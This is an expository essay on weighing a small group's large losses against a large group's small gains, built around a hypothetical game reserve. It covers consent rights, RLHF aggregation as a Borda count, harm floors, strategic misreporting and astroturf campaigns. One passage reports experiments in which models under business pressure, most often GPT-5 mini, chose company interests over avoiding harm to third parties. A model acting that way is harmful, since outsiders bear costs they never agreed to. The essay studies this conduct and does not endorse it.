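International standards recognise such a right for indigenous peoples. The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples forbids governments to relocate them from their land without their free, prior and informed consent. For other projects that affect their land, governments must consult them in good faith to obtain their consent. Consent is free if nobody has threatened or manipulated the community, and prior if officials ask before they approve the project. It is informed if people have been told, in a language they understand, what the project will do, how long it will last and whether it can be reversed. The community makes the decision through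 its own institutions and can refuse.

The Declaration isn't a binding treaty, and governments dispute whether the duty to seek consent gives communities a veto in cases other than relocation. Some legal bodies have required consent. In the 1970s Kenya evicted Endorois herders from land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. In a decision published in 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in favour of the Endorois and held that Kenya must obtain their consent to any project with a major impact on their territory.

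The right also excludes many of the local people who bear the costs. Colorado's ranchers don't have it, and neither do poor farmers whom no government recognises as indigenous. Tanzania voted for the Declaration but doesn't accept that the Maasai or any other group in the country is indigenous in the relevant sense.

If the herders had a right to refuse the reserve, they could turn down the $500 and ask for more. The distant households could afford up to $20,000 a year for each family, twenty times its income. But if every family had its own veto, the last one to sign could demand almost the whole surplus of $19.5 million, and the deal might collapse. A collective decision would avoid this, though 501 families could then outvote 499. Poverty also weakens consent, since a hungry family may accept a bad offer if it can't wait for a better one.

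A more general objection is that a veto lets a few people block large benefits for many. A village could refuse a power line that would supply a million homes. Scanlon raises a similar problem for the view of the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who accepts a moral rule only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule. One person who thought the poor undeserving could then rule out any duty to help them. Scanlon would have people weigh their reasons for rejecting a rule against other people's reasons for wanting it.

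His alternative is fairer in principle, but somebody has to judge whether a refusal is reasonable, and herders in Madagascar have little reason to trust officials to do that, given their record. A compromise is to require consent where people could lose their homes or livelihoods. Elsewhere, an independent court could approve a project over people's objections if the project compensates them in full.

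Animals can't give or refuse consent. If the people beside a forest turn down a reserve and go on snaring antelope, their right to refuse protects them but not the antelope. A government can limit that right, just as it lets farmers own cattle but forbids torturing the animals. Eggel and Martin's *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts* applies limited aggregation to these disputes. If animals' own interests count, an elephant's interest in staying alive could be serious enough to weigh against a farmer's harvest, even when the $2 that a distant household would pay for the elephant is not.

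## What do AI training methods do with the two groups?

A developer who pools people's choices between answers applies a rule for weighing the two groups without deliberately choosing it, as a government would have to. In the reserve example, that rule gives the herders almost no influence.

### One local household in 10,000

A random sample of 10,000 raters from the example would include one local household on average, and 37% of such samples would include none.

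Real datasets often have fewer people. PRISM, a survey about AI, has 1,500 respondents in 75 countries. Community Alignment, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, has just over 3,000 annotators in five countries, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues. A random sample of 1,500 households from the example would have about a one in seven chance of including a local household, and a sample of 3,000 would have about a one in four chance. PRISM is more varied than most surveys of its kind, but its respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, so a herder on $1,000 a year would be even less likely to appear in it than in a random sample.

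If a herder does take part, a choice between two answers still doesn't record what the family would lose. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines richer data from PRISM, whose respondents were asked to describe in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. Some people wanted guardrails that others rejected, and many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A herder answering such a question could write that a reserve would halve the family's income, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give that answer.

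### How pooled choices become a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing. They proved that when raters have different interests, the scores fitted by pooled training rank the options as a Borda count would. In this voting method, an option earns points for each option it beats on each ballot.

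The reason is fairly simple. Suppose the developer compares every pair of options equally often and gives each option its own score $r$. The scores that best fit the choices then satisfy, for every option $y$,

$$\sum_{y'} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}} = \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

The right-hand side adds up the share of raters who prefer $y$ to each alternative, which gives the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the option with the highest Borda count gets the highest score.

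With only two options, this is majority rule. To see what the method leaves out, suppose the government could also create the reserve and pay each herding family slightly more than the $500 it loses. That would cost each distant household just over five cents, so distant households slightly prefer the reserve without payments. The herders prefer the reserve with payments, then no reserve, then the reserve without payments.

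| Option | Borda count, random sample | Borda count, 40% of raters local |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve without payments | 1.9998 | 1.2 |
| Reserve with payments | 1.0001 | 1.4 |
| No reserve | 0.0001 | 0.4 |

In a random sample, the unpaid reserve gets the highest score because nearly everyone would rather keep the five cents. If herders made up 40% of the raters, the paid reserve would win, even though most raters would still prefer the unpaid one. A Borda count can therefore favour a compromise, but here it does so only if herders are more than a third of the raters, regardless of how much they stand to lose.

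### How much strength of feeling gets through

The calculation above assumes that people always choose the option they prefer. If they sometimes make mistakes, and make more of them when they care less, pooled choices contain some information about how strongly people feel.

Suppose people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If two options differ by $\Delta$ in their effect on a person's well-being, that person picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose. If we measure well-being by the logarithm of income, the reserve raises each distant household's well-being by 0.000033 units and lowers each local household's by 0.693. If every household makes one choice, the expected margins are as follows.

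| Consistency of choices ($\beta$) | Distant margin for the reserve | Local margin against it | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 333 | Reject |
| 10 | 1,667 | 998 | Create |
| 100 | 16,667 | 1,000 | Create |
| Perfect consistency | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | Create |

At $\beta = 1$ the distant households choose almost at random, and the pooled result agrees with the sum of well-being. But at that value of $\beta$, a third of the herders would pick the option that halves their income. Once the herders choose correctly more than about 98% of the time, the reserve wins. Each herder adds at most one choice, so the herders' margin can't exceed 1,000, while the distant households' margin keeps growing as people choose more consistently.

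In practice, distant people might choose the forest every time, since doing so costs them nothing. Their consistency would then look like strong feeling.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, measures how much this kind of problem can cost. Their measure, distortion, compares a training method with the best available policy:

$$\text{distortion} = \max \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the trained model}}$$

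The maximum is over all situations the method might face. A distortion of 10 means people could get as little as a tenth of the benefit they could have had.

Assuming that raters make mistakes in the way just described, Gölz and his co-authors show that no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\beta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It looks for a model whose answers win at least half of head-to-head comparisons against any other model's. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, even without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no upper limit, depending on which pairs of answers the developer compares. At $\beta = 20$, the best method guarantees about a tenth of the achievable benefit, and RLHF guarantees at most a twentieth.

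The limit depends on $\beta$ because when people choose consistently, their choices reveal little about how much they have at stake. On a scale where the largest possible stake is 1, at $\beta = 20$ a person with a stake of 0.2 picks the better option 98% of the time, and a person with a stake of 1 picks it almost always. Their choices look nearly the same in the data, although one has five times as much to lose. These are worst cases, so a particular model may do much better.

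### More raters or more weight

A developer who worries about the herders might recruit more of them as raters. For the herders to win a choice between two options for the reserve, they would have to make up more than half of the 10,000 raters, about 5,000 times their share of the population. But they would then also have a majority on questions that hardly affect them, such as how a chatbot should explain mortgages to people in distant cities.

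If a developer instead multiplies the herders' gains and losses by 40, the herders' influence rises a great deal on questions about the reserve and very little on questions about mortgages, where they have almost nothing at stake.

Survey organisations often interview extra members of a small group and then scale their answers down to the group's share of the population. This improves the estimate of what the group wants without giving the group more influence over the result. A developer who recruits extra herders needs to decide whether the aim is to estimate their preferences better or to give them more influence.

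Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a developer can set how much each rater's choices count on each question, training can produce a model that reflects any weighted average of the raters' preferences. They also show that if every rater counts equally on every question, at most one set of preferences can fit the choices exactly, and asking different questions won't change that. To weight raters differently, the developer needs to know who made each choice, and pooled training ignores that information. Choosing good weights also requires some knowledge of what each person has at stake.

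They also show that a pooled model has, on average, the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. In the reserve example, that would mean following a herder on about one question in 10,001. This may overstate the herders' influence, because developers usually then train the model further towards the higher-scoring answer.

### The impact vector

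The main idea of Wojtowicz and colleagues is to stop working with a model's internal settings and to work with its effects on people. They describe every option by a list of features. For a question $z$ with two options, the vector $\alpha_z$ lists how the options differ on each feature, and $\theta_n$ lists how much person $n$ gains from one unit of each. If the model picks the first option with probability $p_z$, its impact vector is

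$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ means the average over the questions people will ask. Person $n$'s welfare, compared with a model that tosses a coin, is then

$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

This is an inner product, which multiplies each entry of one list by the matching entry of the other and adds the results.

The reserve example needs only two features, whether the forest is protected and each local family's income in dollars. The difference between creating the reserve and not creating it is $\alpha = (1, -500)$. A distant household values the forest at $2 and is indifferent to the herders' income, so its $\theta$ is $(2, 0)$. A herder's $\theta$ is $(0, 1)$. If the government follows the model's advice and the model always recommends the reserve, then $\psi = (0.5, -250)$. Each distant household gains $1 and each herding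 family loses $250. These are half the $2 gain and $500 loss from creating the reserve, because the coin toss would have created it half the time anyway.

Because welfare is linear in $\psi$, finding the best model is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. A promise to protect somebody can be added to the programme as another constraint.

### A floor on harm

In this notation, a harm floor is the condition $U_n \geq b_n$ for each person, where $b_n$ is the level of the floor. The developer looks for the largest total that meets every floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the result is the same as maximising

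$$\sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\, U_n$$

where $w_n$ is the person's ordinary weight. The extra weight $\eta_n$ can be positive only for people whose floor constrains the result, and it is zero for everyone else.

If the developer sets the herders' floor at zero, the model can recommend the reserve only half the time. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the calculation adds 39 to each herder's weight, so a local dollar counts 40 times as much as a distant one. With ten times as many distant endorsers, it would count 400 times as much. Because the herders' weight grows with the number of distant endorsers, no number of endorsers can override the floor, whereas under the British distributional weights the herders lost once there were 100 million distant households.

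The extra weight also measures the cost of the protection. Raising every herder's floor by one dollar would lower the total by $39,000, or $39 for each family protected. If the model could also recommend a reserve that pays the herders, the floor would push it towards that option, which would cost everyone else much less.

However, how much a floor protects people depends heavily on the baseline the developer chooses. A floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than under a coin toss, but the herders currently have no reserve, so a model that recommends the reserve half the time would still cost them an average of $250 a year. To protect their present income, the developer would have to set the floor at plus $250, and the model would then never recommend the unpaid reserve.

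A milder version allows some loss if society gains enough. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 measures a person's public spirit, and the rule accepts an option if

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{personal loss} \;\leq\; \gamma\times\text{average gain}$$

A person with a $\gamma$ of zero accepts no loss. The unpaid reserve brings an average gain of about $1.95 per household, so a herder would need a $\gamma$ of about 0.996 to accept a loss of $500. The herder would have to weigh the average household's gain about 256 times as heavily as the family's own income.

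### A limit on costs to other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that one person's choice imposes on others. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a constraint on the cost of accommodating any one person. For each person $n$, they average the preferences of everyone else and require

$$\bar{\theta}_{-n}\cdot\psi \;\geq\; \bar{\theta}_{-n}\cdot\psi_0 - b_n$$

Here $\psi_0$ is the impact of a reference model, and $b_n$ is now the largest loss the developer will let other people bear because of that person. When this limit binds, the person's weight falls relative to everyone else's.

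This could be useful against a rater who wants a model to insult other people. But in the reserve example, everyone else loses the most when the model accommodates the herders. If the reference model always recommends the reserve and the developer allows no loss, the limit prevents the model from protecting the herders. A developer who applied both constraints could find that no model satisfies them. With millions of people, leaving one person out hardly changes the average, so the limit mostly keeps the model from lowering the total.

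People can also impose a cost on others without doing anything wrong. The herders impose a cost only in the sense that other people want something that would take the herders' grazing land.

### Tests on people's choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried their methods on four sets of real choices. In one measurement, they compared the highest achievable total welfare with the total when each person is equally likely to decide.

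| What people chose between | Welfare lost by following a random person | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Charities that could receive donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an accident | 41.8% | 41 points |

People largely agreed about which features should count in favour of a patient or charity, but disagreed about how much. Opposite opinions were more common on chatbot answers and accidents.

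In the reserve example, the two groups want opposite things and one has far more at stake, a combination the researchers say their data generally lack. They prove that when a small group cares strongly about an outcome and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, following a randomly chosen person can capture an arbitrarily small share of the achievable welfare. On the logarithmic measure, the loss in the reserve example would be about 200%, because the model would almost always recommend the worse option.

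On the chatbot data, maximising total welfare and pooled RLHF each left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. With a harm floor, nobody fell below the set level. Average welfare dropped as the floor rose, mostly because of the small number of people it protected.

These results depend on the assumption that people's welfare is linear in the chosen features, so losing a second dollar reduces welfare as much as losing the first. Developers can relax this assumption by adding squared features. Doing so improved predictions on both of the researchers' measures only in the kidney dataset, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. Across all four datasets, using the linear version when the squared one was right would have lost at most 4% of the achievable welfare.

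That is reassuring for those datasets, but the floor may not protect a family that loses half its income. Because $U_n$ is an average over all questions, many slightly better answers about the weather could keep a herder above the floor despite one disastrous answer about land. A developer would need a separate constraint on livelihoods to prevent this.

The strength of a person's preferences is also an estimate, based on how consistently the person chooses. Someone who always picks the forest can appear to care enormously. Estimates of whose inclusion leaves other people worst off are especially unreliable. When the researchers split each person's choices in half and made these estimates separately from each half, the two sets had a correlation of 0.39 for chatbot answers and only 0.08 for accidents. It would be hard to defend reducing anyone's influence based on such estimates.

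A floor also protects only the people whose preferences are in the data. If none of the annotators are herders, the developer has no $\theta_n$ for a herder and can't calculate a floor.

### Systems whose designers chose the weights

In some projects, people decide openly whose preferences should count for more. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described one such project, WeBuildAI, in 2019. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of the charity 412 Food Rescue helped build a system that recommends where to send donated food. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and combined the models' rankings of possible recipients by Borda count. Participants also decided how much weight each group's rankings should have.

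Wojtowicz and colleagues reused the project's data on 19 participants, who each made 45 choices. The options differed in seven ways, including distance, the poverty of the area and how recently the organisation had received food.

If each group's total weight is fixed, its size no longer determines its influence. If distant endorsers and herders each had half the total weight, a herding family's vote would count 10,000 times as much as a distant household's, and the vote on the reserve would be a tie. This helps only if somebody recognises the herders as a group.

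*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) puts weights on outcomes instead of groups. Earlier projects asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues asked which of two overall results, described in numbers, was better. In one question, the option with 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list also had 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from deprived areas. People could answer that the options were too close to call.

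Each of 26 participants answered about 40 questions, and the researchers averaged their weights. They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted score and tested it in a simulation based on US records from 2019.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current US policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
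| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients from deprived areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles each heart travels | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The new policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, while the current policy achieved 66%. A simpler policy that considered only years of life cut the transplant rate for hard-to-match patients to 56.2%. The new policy raised their rate slightly with a weight of only 0.10 on those patients, so a modest weight can protect a small group if its losses are among the outcomes counted.

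The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. People waiting for a heart might choose quite different weights. Each participant counted equally in the average, although they disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation of the weight on hard-to-match patients was 0.16, larger than the average weight. Zilberstein and colleagues say that the answers could be combined in other ways.

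A similar survey about the reserve could list local income beside forest cover and tell every distant household that a thousand local families would lose half their income. That would correct a serious fault in ordinary pairwise feedback, which can leave out the families entirely. But the distant households' answers would still almost entirely determine how much weight local income receives.

### How models rank shareholders, employees and communities

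A trained model may favour some groups even if nobody intended it to. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Each version ranked five groups in eight business decisions, 50 times per decision. In a decision about cutting costs, for example, shareholders wanted higher margins, employees wanted no layoffs and local communities wanted to keep jobs in the area.

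| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average rank of shareholders (1 is highest) | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Average rank of customers | 2.88 | 1.88 |

Park reports that the training lowered the priority of shareholders and raised that of customers and employees, all by statistically significant amounts. The changes for communities and sustainability were not statistically significant, so there was no clear gain for the people who live near a company.

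The rankings were about as unequal after training as before. Park's measure of distance from equal treatment fell from 0.316 to 0.300. A company that uses such a model to compare options may adopt the model's priorities without knowing what they are.

Park also gave commercial models a choice between two options in 20 business situations. One option matched the values that AI companies say they train for, such as safety and honesty, and the other served the company's interests. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the first option when the question was neutral. Park then added pressure by telling the models that the company faced a crisis, strong competitors or demanding shareholders.

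| Majority switched to the company's interests | All situations | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, after training | 5 of 57 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 | 1 of 9 |

All three models gave way most often on harm to third parties, meaning people outside the transaction. The herders would be third parties if a ministry or company asked a model about the reserve. But there were only nine cases per model, and GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small models from 2025. Newer ones may behave differently.

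Neither experiment reproduces the conflict over the reserve. Park kept the ranking tasks generic, so the one about costs leaves out how many people are in each group and how much each would lose. The results on Borda counts and distortion describe particular training methods, so they don't settle how commercial models behave. Companies combine feedback with written principles and other techniques, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the companies disclose little about the process.

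A more direct test would be to give a model the reserve example and change one number at a time. If the herders' loss stayed at $500 each while the number of distant households rose from 10 million to 100 million, a model that added up well-being would switch from rejecting the reserve to recommending it. A model that applied a harm floor would give the same answer both times. The tester could then hold the numbers fixed and vary only whether the question mentions the herders.

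## What happens when people answer strategically or the wrong people are asked?

Every rule for weighing the two groups, from a dollar total to a harm floor, depends on the answers people give. The reserve example has so far assumed that each household reports its gain or loss honestly. But once people know what their answers will be used for, many of them can get a better outcome for themselves by misreporting.

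### Who gains by misreporting

Suppose officials ask every household what it would gain or lose from the reserve, and create it if total gains exceed total losses. A distant household that values the reserve at $2 has very different incentives depending on who pays.

| What the distant household expects to pay | Its best answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because a donor covers the cost | As much as it can plausibly claim |
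| Whatever amount it names | Almost nothing |
| A fixed $1 | As much as it can plausibly claim |
| A fixed $3 | Zero |

A household that must pay the amount it names has a reason to understate it and let others pay, since one answer in ten million hardly affects the decision. Carson and Czajkowski write in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* that in 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson saw this kind of understatement as the main problem with using surveys to decide on public goods. If a household values the forest at $2 but instead expects a fixed $3 charge, it would lose a dollar, so it answers zero. Carson and Czajkowski expect open questions to produce many zeros and few very small sums for this reason. Diamond and Hausman had taken a similar pattern as a sign that people were thinking of donations.

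A herder who expects compensation equal to the stated loss has an incentive to overstate it. If all thousand families claim $5,000 instead of $500, the local total rises to $5 million, and the reserve still goes ahead. Families who want the payment must keep their claims below about $20,000 each, because above that the reserve would be rejected and nobody would be paid. Families who only want to stop the reserve have no reason to stay below that amount. But a family that claims $5,000 has still lost $500, so evidence of exaggeration is a reason to check the loss, not to dismiss it.

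### Questions that reward an honest answer

In 2007 Carson and the economist Theodore Groves set out when a survey question gives people a reason to tell the truth. The question must first be consequential, meaning that people think their answers might affect what the government does, and care about the result. Otherwise a random answer serves them as well as any other. An honest answer is then the best one under these conditions:

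- The question is a single yes-or-no choice between a plan at a stated price and the present situation.
- A larger share of yes answers never makes the plan less likely.
- The government can make everyone pay if the plan goes ahead, however they voted.
- The offer is take-it-or-leave-it, so the answer affects no later offer.

A household that values the reserve at $2 and faces a compulsory tax of $1.50 can help itself only by voting yes. If payment were voluntary, a household that valued the reserve at $1 could vote yes and later refuse to pay. If officials might later offer a lower price, the $2 household could vote no and wait for it. Carson notes that the same conditions apply to an advisory survey as to a binding ballot.

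Several of the surveys that put values on distant approval and local losses asked each person more than one question. The Exxon Valdez interviewers asked about a second price, the Colorado wolf survey gave each person eight choices, and the Malagasy families made six choices among three options. Carson and Czajkowski explain that researchers ask for more answers because they learn so little about each person from a single yes or no. The extra answers make a survey cheaper, but they may also let people bargain or vote tactically.

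Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, worked out further conditions under which a series of yes-or-no questions can also reward honesty. They then ran a field experiment in which some participants' decisions were financially binding and others' had no direct financial consequences. Their results suggest that people can answer honestly in surveys if they think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy, though telling respondents that a survey matters doesn't ensure they believe it.

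The same approach could work for the people who lose. Officials could ask the herders to vote on a reserve that pays every local household $600 a year, with no second offer if they refuse. A family should vote yes if it expects to lose $500 and no if it expects to lose $800. Researchers could estimate willingness to accept (WTA) by varying the offer between groups, without asking anyone to name a sum. Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, argue that the large gaps between the two measures in earlier studies may come partly from questions that did not reward honest answers. Better questions may therefore avoid some of the gap that makes economists wary of asking about WTA.

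But herders would have to believe that the government would pay. Around the Malagasy corridor, the first compensation projects began eight years after the restrictions, so a family there could reasonably vote against a generous offer.

### The mean and the median

Some decisions call for a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose five people must settle how many square kilometres of forest to leave open for grazing, and they want 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If officials take the mean of the answers, the result is 4. But the person who wants 8 can get it by reporting 28, which raises the mean to 8. If officials refused any answer above 10, that person could raise the mean only to 4.4.

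If officials take the median, the middle answer, a report of 28 leaves the result at 4. The person who wants 8 can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would push it further from 8. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The median is strategyproof when each person has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from that favourite.

The median also stays at 4 however much anyone has at stake. Suppose the person who wants 8 is a herder who loses $100 for each square kilometre short of 8, while the other four each lose $1 for each square kilometre away from their preferred level. At 4, the herder loses $400 and the others lose $8 in total. At 8, the herder loses nothing and the others lose $20 in total. The herder's lie about wanting 28 would have led to the better result, but someone who stood to lose only $1 per square kilometre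 could have told the same lie.

The median resists exaggeration because only the order of the answers matters. For the same reason, a herder can't show that their loss is a hundred times as large as anyone else's. In the full reserve example, the herders couldn't noticeably move the median whatever they reported.

Officials can avoid this if they learn the stakes from somewhere other than the answers. If they weight each answer by what the person loses per square kilometre, the herder has 100 of the 104 votes, and the weighted median is 8. Nobody gains by misreporting their favourite level, as long as people can't change their own weight by what they report.

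### Why no voting rule solves the problem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that the difficulty is general. If a voting rule can select any of three or more options, and people can rank the options in any order, then either the rule always follows one particular person's first choice or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting. The theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote, which has only two options. The median is exempt only because people's preferences have to fit a pattern.

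The Borda count, which pooled AI training resembles, is also vulnerable to strategic answers. Suppose 60% of raters live far away and 40% are herders, and they compare a reserve that pays the herders, a reserve that doesn't, and no reserve.

| What the raters report | Reserve without payments | Reserve with payments | No reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.2 | **1.4** | 0.4 |
| Distant raters put the paid reserve last | **1.2** | 0.8 | 1.0 |
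| Herders respond by putting no reserve first | 1.2 | 0.4 | **1.4** |

If everyone answers honestly, the paid reserve wins. The distant raters slightly prefer not to pay, so they falsely rank the paid reserve last, and the unpaid reserve wins. The herders can prevent that by falsely ranking "no reserve" first. Then "no reserve" wins, though every rater would rather have the paid reserve.

### Charging people for influence

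Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments let people report how much they care and charge them for the effect of their reports. They are named after three economists, and the Groves is the one who worked with Carson. Everyone reports a dollar value for each option, and officials choose the option $x^*$ with the highest total. Person $i$ then pays

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

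where $v_j(x)$ is the value person $j$ reports for option $x$. The payment is what everyone else loses because person $i$ took part.

Suppose three distant people value a reserve at $2 each and one herder would lose $5. The reserve goes ahead by $6 to $5. If any one of the three were left out, it would fail by $4 to $5, so each of them pays the $1 difference. None of them would gain by claiming $100, because the reserve would go ahead anyway and the payment would still be $1. The herder could stop the reserve by claiming a loss of $7, but would then owe the $6 that the others lose, which is more than the $5 loss avoided.

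The herder in this example still loses $5 and gets nothing. Officials can't give the herder the $3 they collect, because the herder could then get more by claiming a $5.90 loss, which would raise each distant person's payment to $1.90.

VCG payments also favour wealthy people, as quadratic voting does when people buy votes with money. The herding families would each need to report losses of more than $20,000 to stop the full reserve, and any family whose report changed the outcome would owe money it doesn't have.

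Groups can also cheat together. If all thousand families agreed to claim $30,000 each, their claims would total $30 million and the reserve would fail. It would still fail if any one family's claim were removed, so no family would pay anything. Ten million distant households could do the same, though they would find it harder to organise.

### Raters who want to steer a model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who can try to influence a model's behaviour by answering every comparison as if they had different preferences. They found that two existing methods for training on diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater could make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

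They also used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that ensuring honest answers can greatly reduce welfare if raters' preferences can take any form. With $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. For 100 raters, that is 1%. Like the theorem, this bound describes the worst case, and a particular group of raters may do far better.

Their own method does not require payments, which they consider often impractical. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, with a margin of error, and then takes the median rater's weight on each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the developer chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error. If each rater makes $n$ comparisons and the answers have $d$ features, then, leaving out constants and smaller terms,

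$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{welfare lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are larger when the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. A rater who makes four times as many comparisons can gain only about half as much by lying. Adding raters reduces the first part of the welfare loss but increases the second. A developer who doubles the number of raters has to ask each of them for four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

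These guarantees rely on assumptions that the reserve example doesn't satisfy. The model must be able to adjust each feature independently, but the families lose income because the government protects the forest. The median weight on each feature must also be close to the average weight, which is unlikely if a few people have far more at stake than everyone else.

Suppose a developer applied the method anyway to nine distant raters and one herder. Each distant rater values the forest at $2 and puts no weight on the herder's income, while the herder cares only about the $500. The reserve would cause an average loss of $48.20 per rater, but the trained model would recommend it because the median weights are $2 for the forest and zero for the herder's income. Neither the herder's truthful answer nor exaggeration by any one rater would change that recommendation.

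Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems and don't measure how often real raters lie. Many paid raters probably don't want to steer the model, but they may have another reason to misreport. If a company checks quality by comparing each rater with the majority, a herder who wants to keep the job has an incentive to answer as distant raters do.

### Who ends up in the data

Even honest answers are misleading if they come from the wrong people. Suppose a survey about the reserve is online and in a language that only 50 of the thousand local families can read. The researchers could count each of those answers 20 times to represent all thousand families. But families with internet access and more schooling may be traders, teachers or park staff who need the forest less. If they lose $50 each while everyone else loses $500, the researchers would estimate the local loss at about a tenth of its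 true size.

Researchers can also remove people's answers after collecting them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), researchers studied how public commenters on American AI rules cite evidence, and dropped all 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. Individuals had written about 80% of those. The cutoff was reasonable for that study, but a developer who trained a model on the remaining comments would have much less input from ordinary people. Even a one-line comment can warn of serious harm, such as a herder's family losing half its income.

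The British housing ministry has piloted an AI tool that helps planners analyse responses to local plans. The tool doesn't weight views, which the project team considers a strength, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). But planners still have to choose whether a summary counts comments or respondents, and counting comments gives more influence to people who write a lot. In Greenwich, 600 respondents had made 3,000 comments.

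### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

Organised campaigns can make a few people look like many. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on gas heaters and encouraged electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

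A consultant, Matt Klink, had hired a company called CiviClick to produce the comments. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. Agency staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Five replied: two said they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about it. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address.

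Even if those five were a random sample of the senders, the share of comments sent without the person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, since 167 people didn't reply. The agency drew no firm conclusion about the whole batch.

The role of AI is also uncertain. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, but its founder denies using AI to write these comments. The company says it contacted more than half a million people, so many senders may be real. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times story, cites agency insiders who said the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But the board had other reasons to hesitate, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue.

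A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area used another platform, Speak4. At least ten emails there went out in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club supported the Southern California rules, but the count comes from the San Francisco Chronicle.

Counting heads usually lets a large group outvote a small one. Apart from any fraud, these cases reverse that problem, because a small group that can afford a campaign can make itself look like a large one. A company that wanted the herders' land could pay for such a campaign, but the herders couldn't.

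### A wind farm and its neighbours

In May 2025 the Queensland government refused permission for the A$1 billion Moonlight Range wind farm. Queensland Government's *Community given a voice on proposed wind farm* (2025) reports more than 550 submissions, 85% of which supported reviewing the project. The planning minister said 88% of local residents opposed the wind farm.

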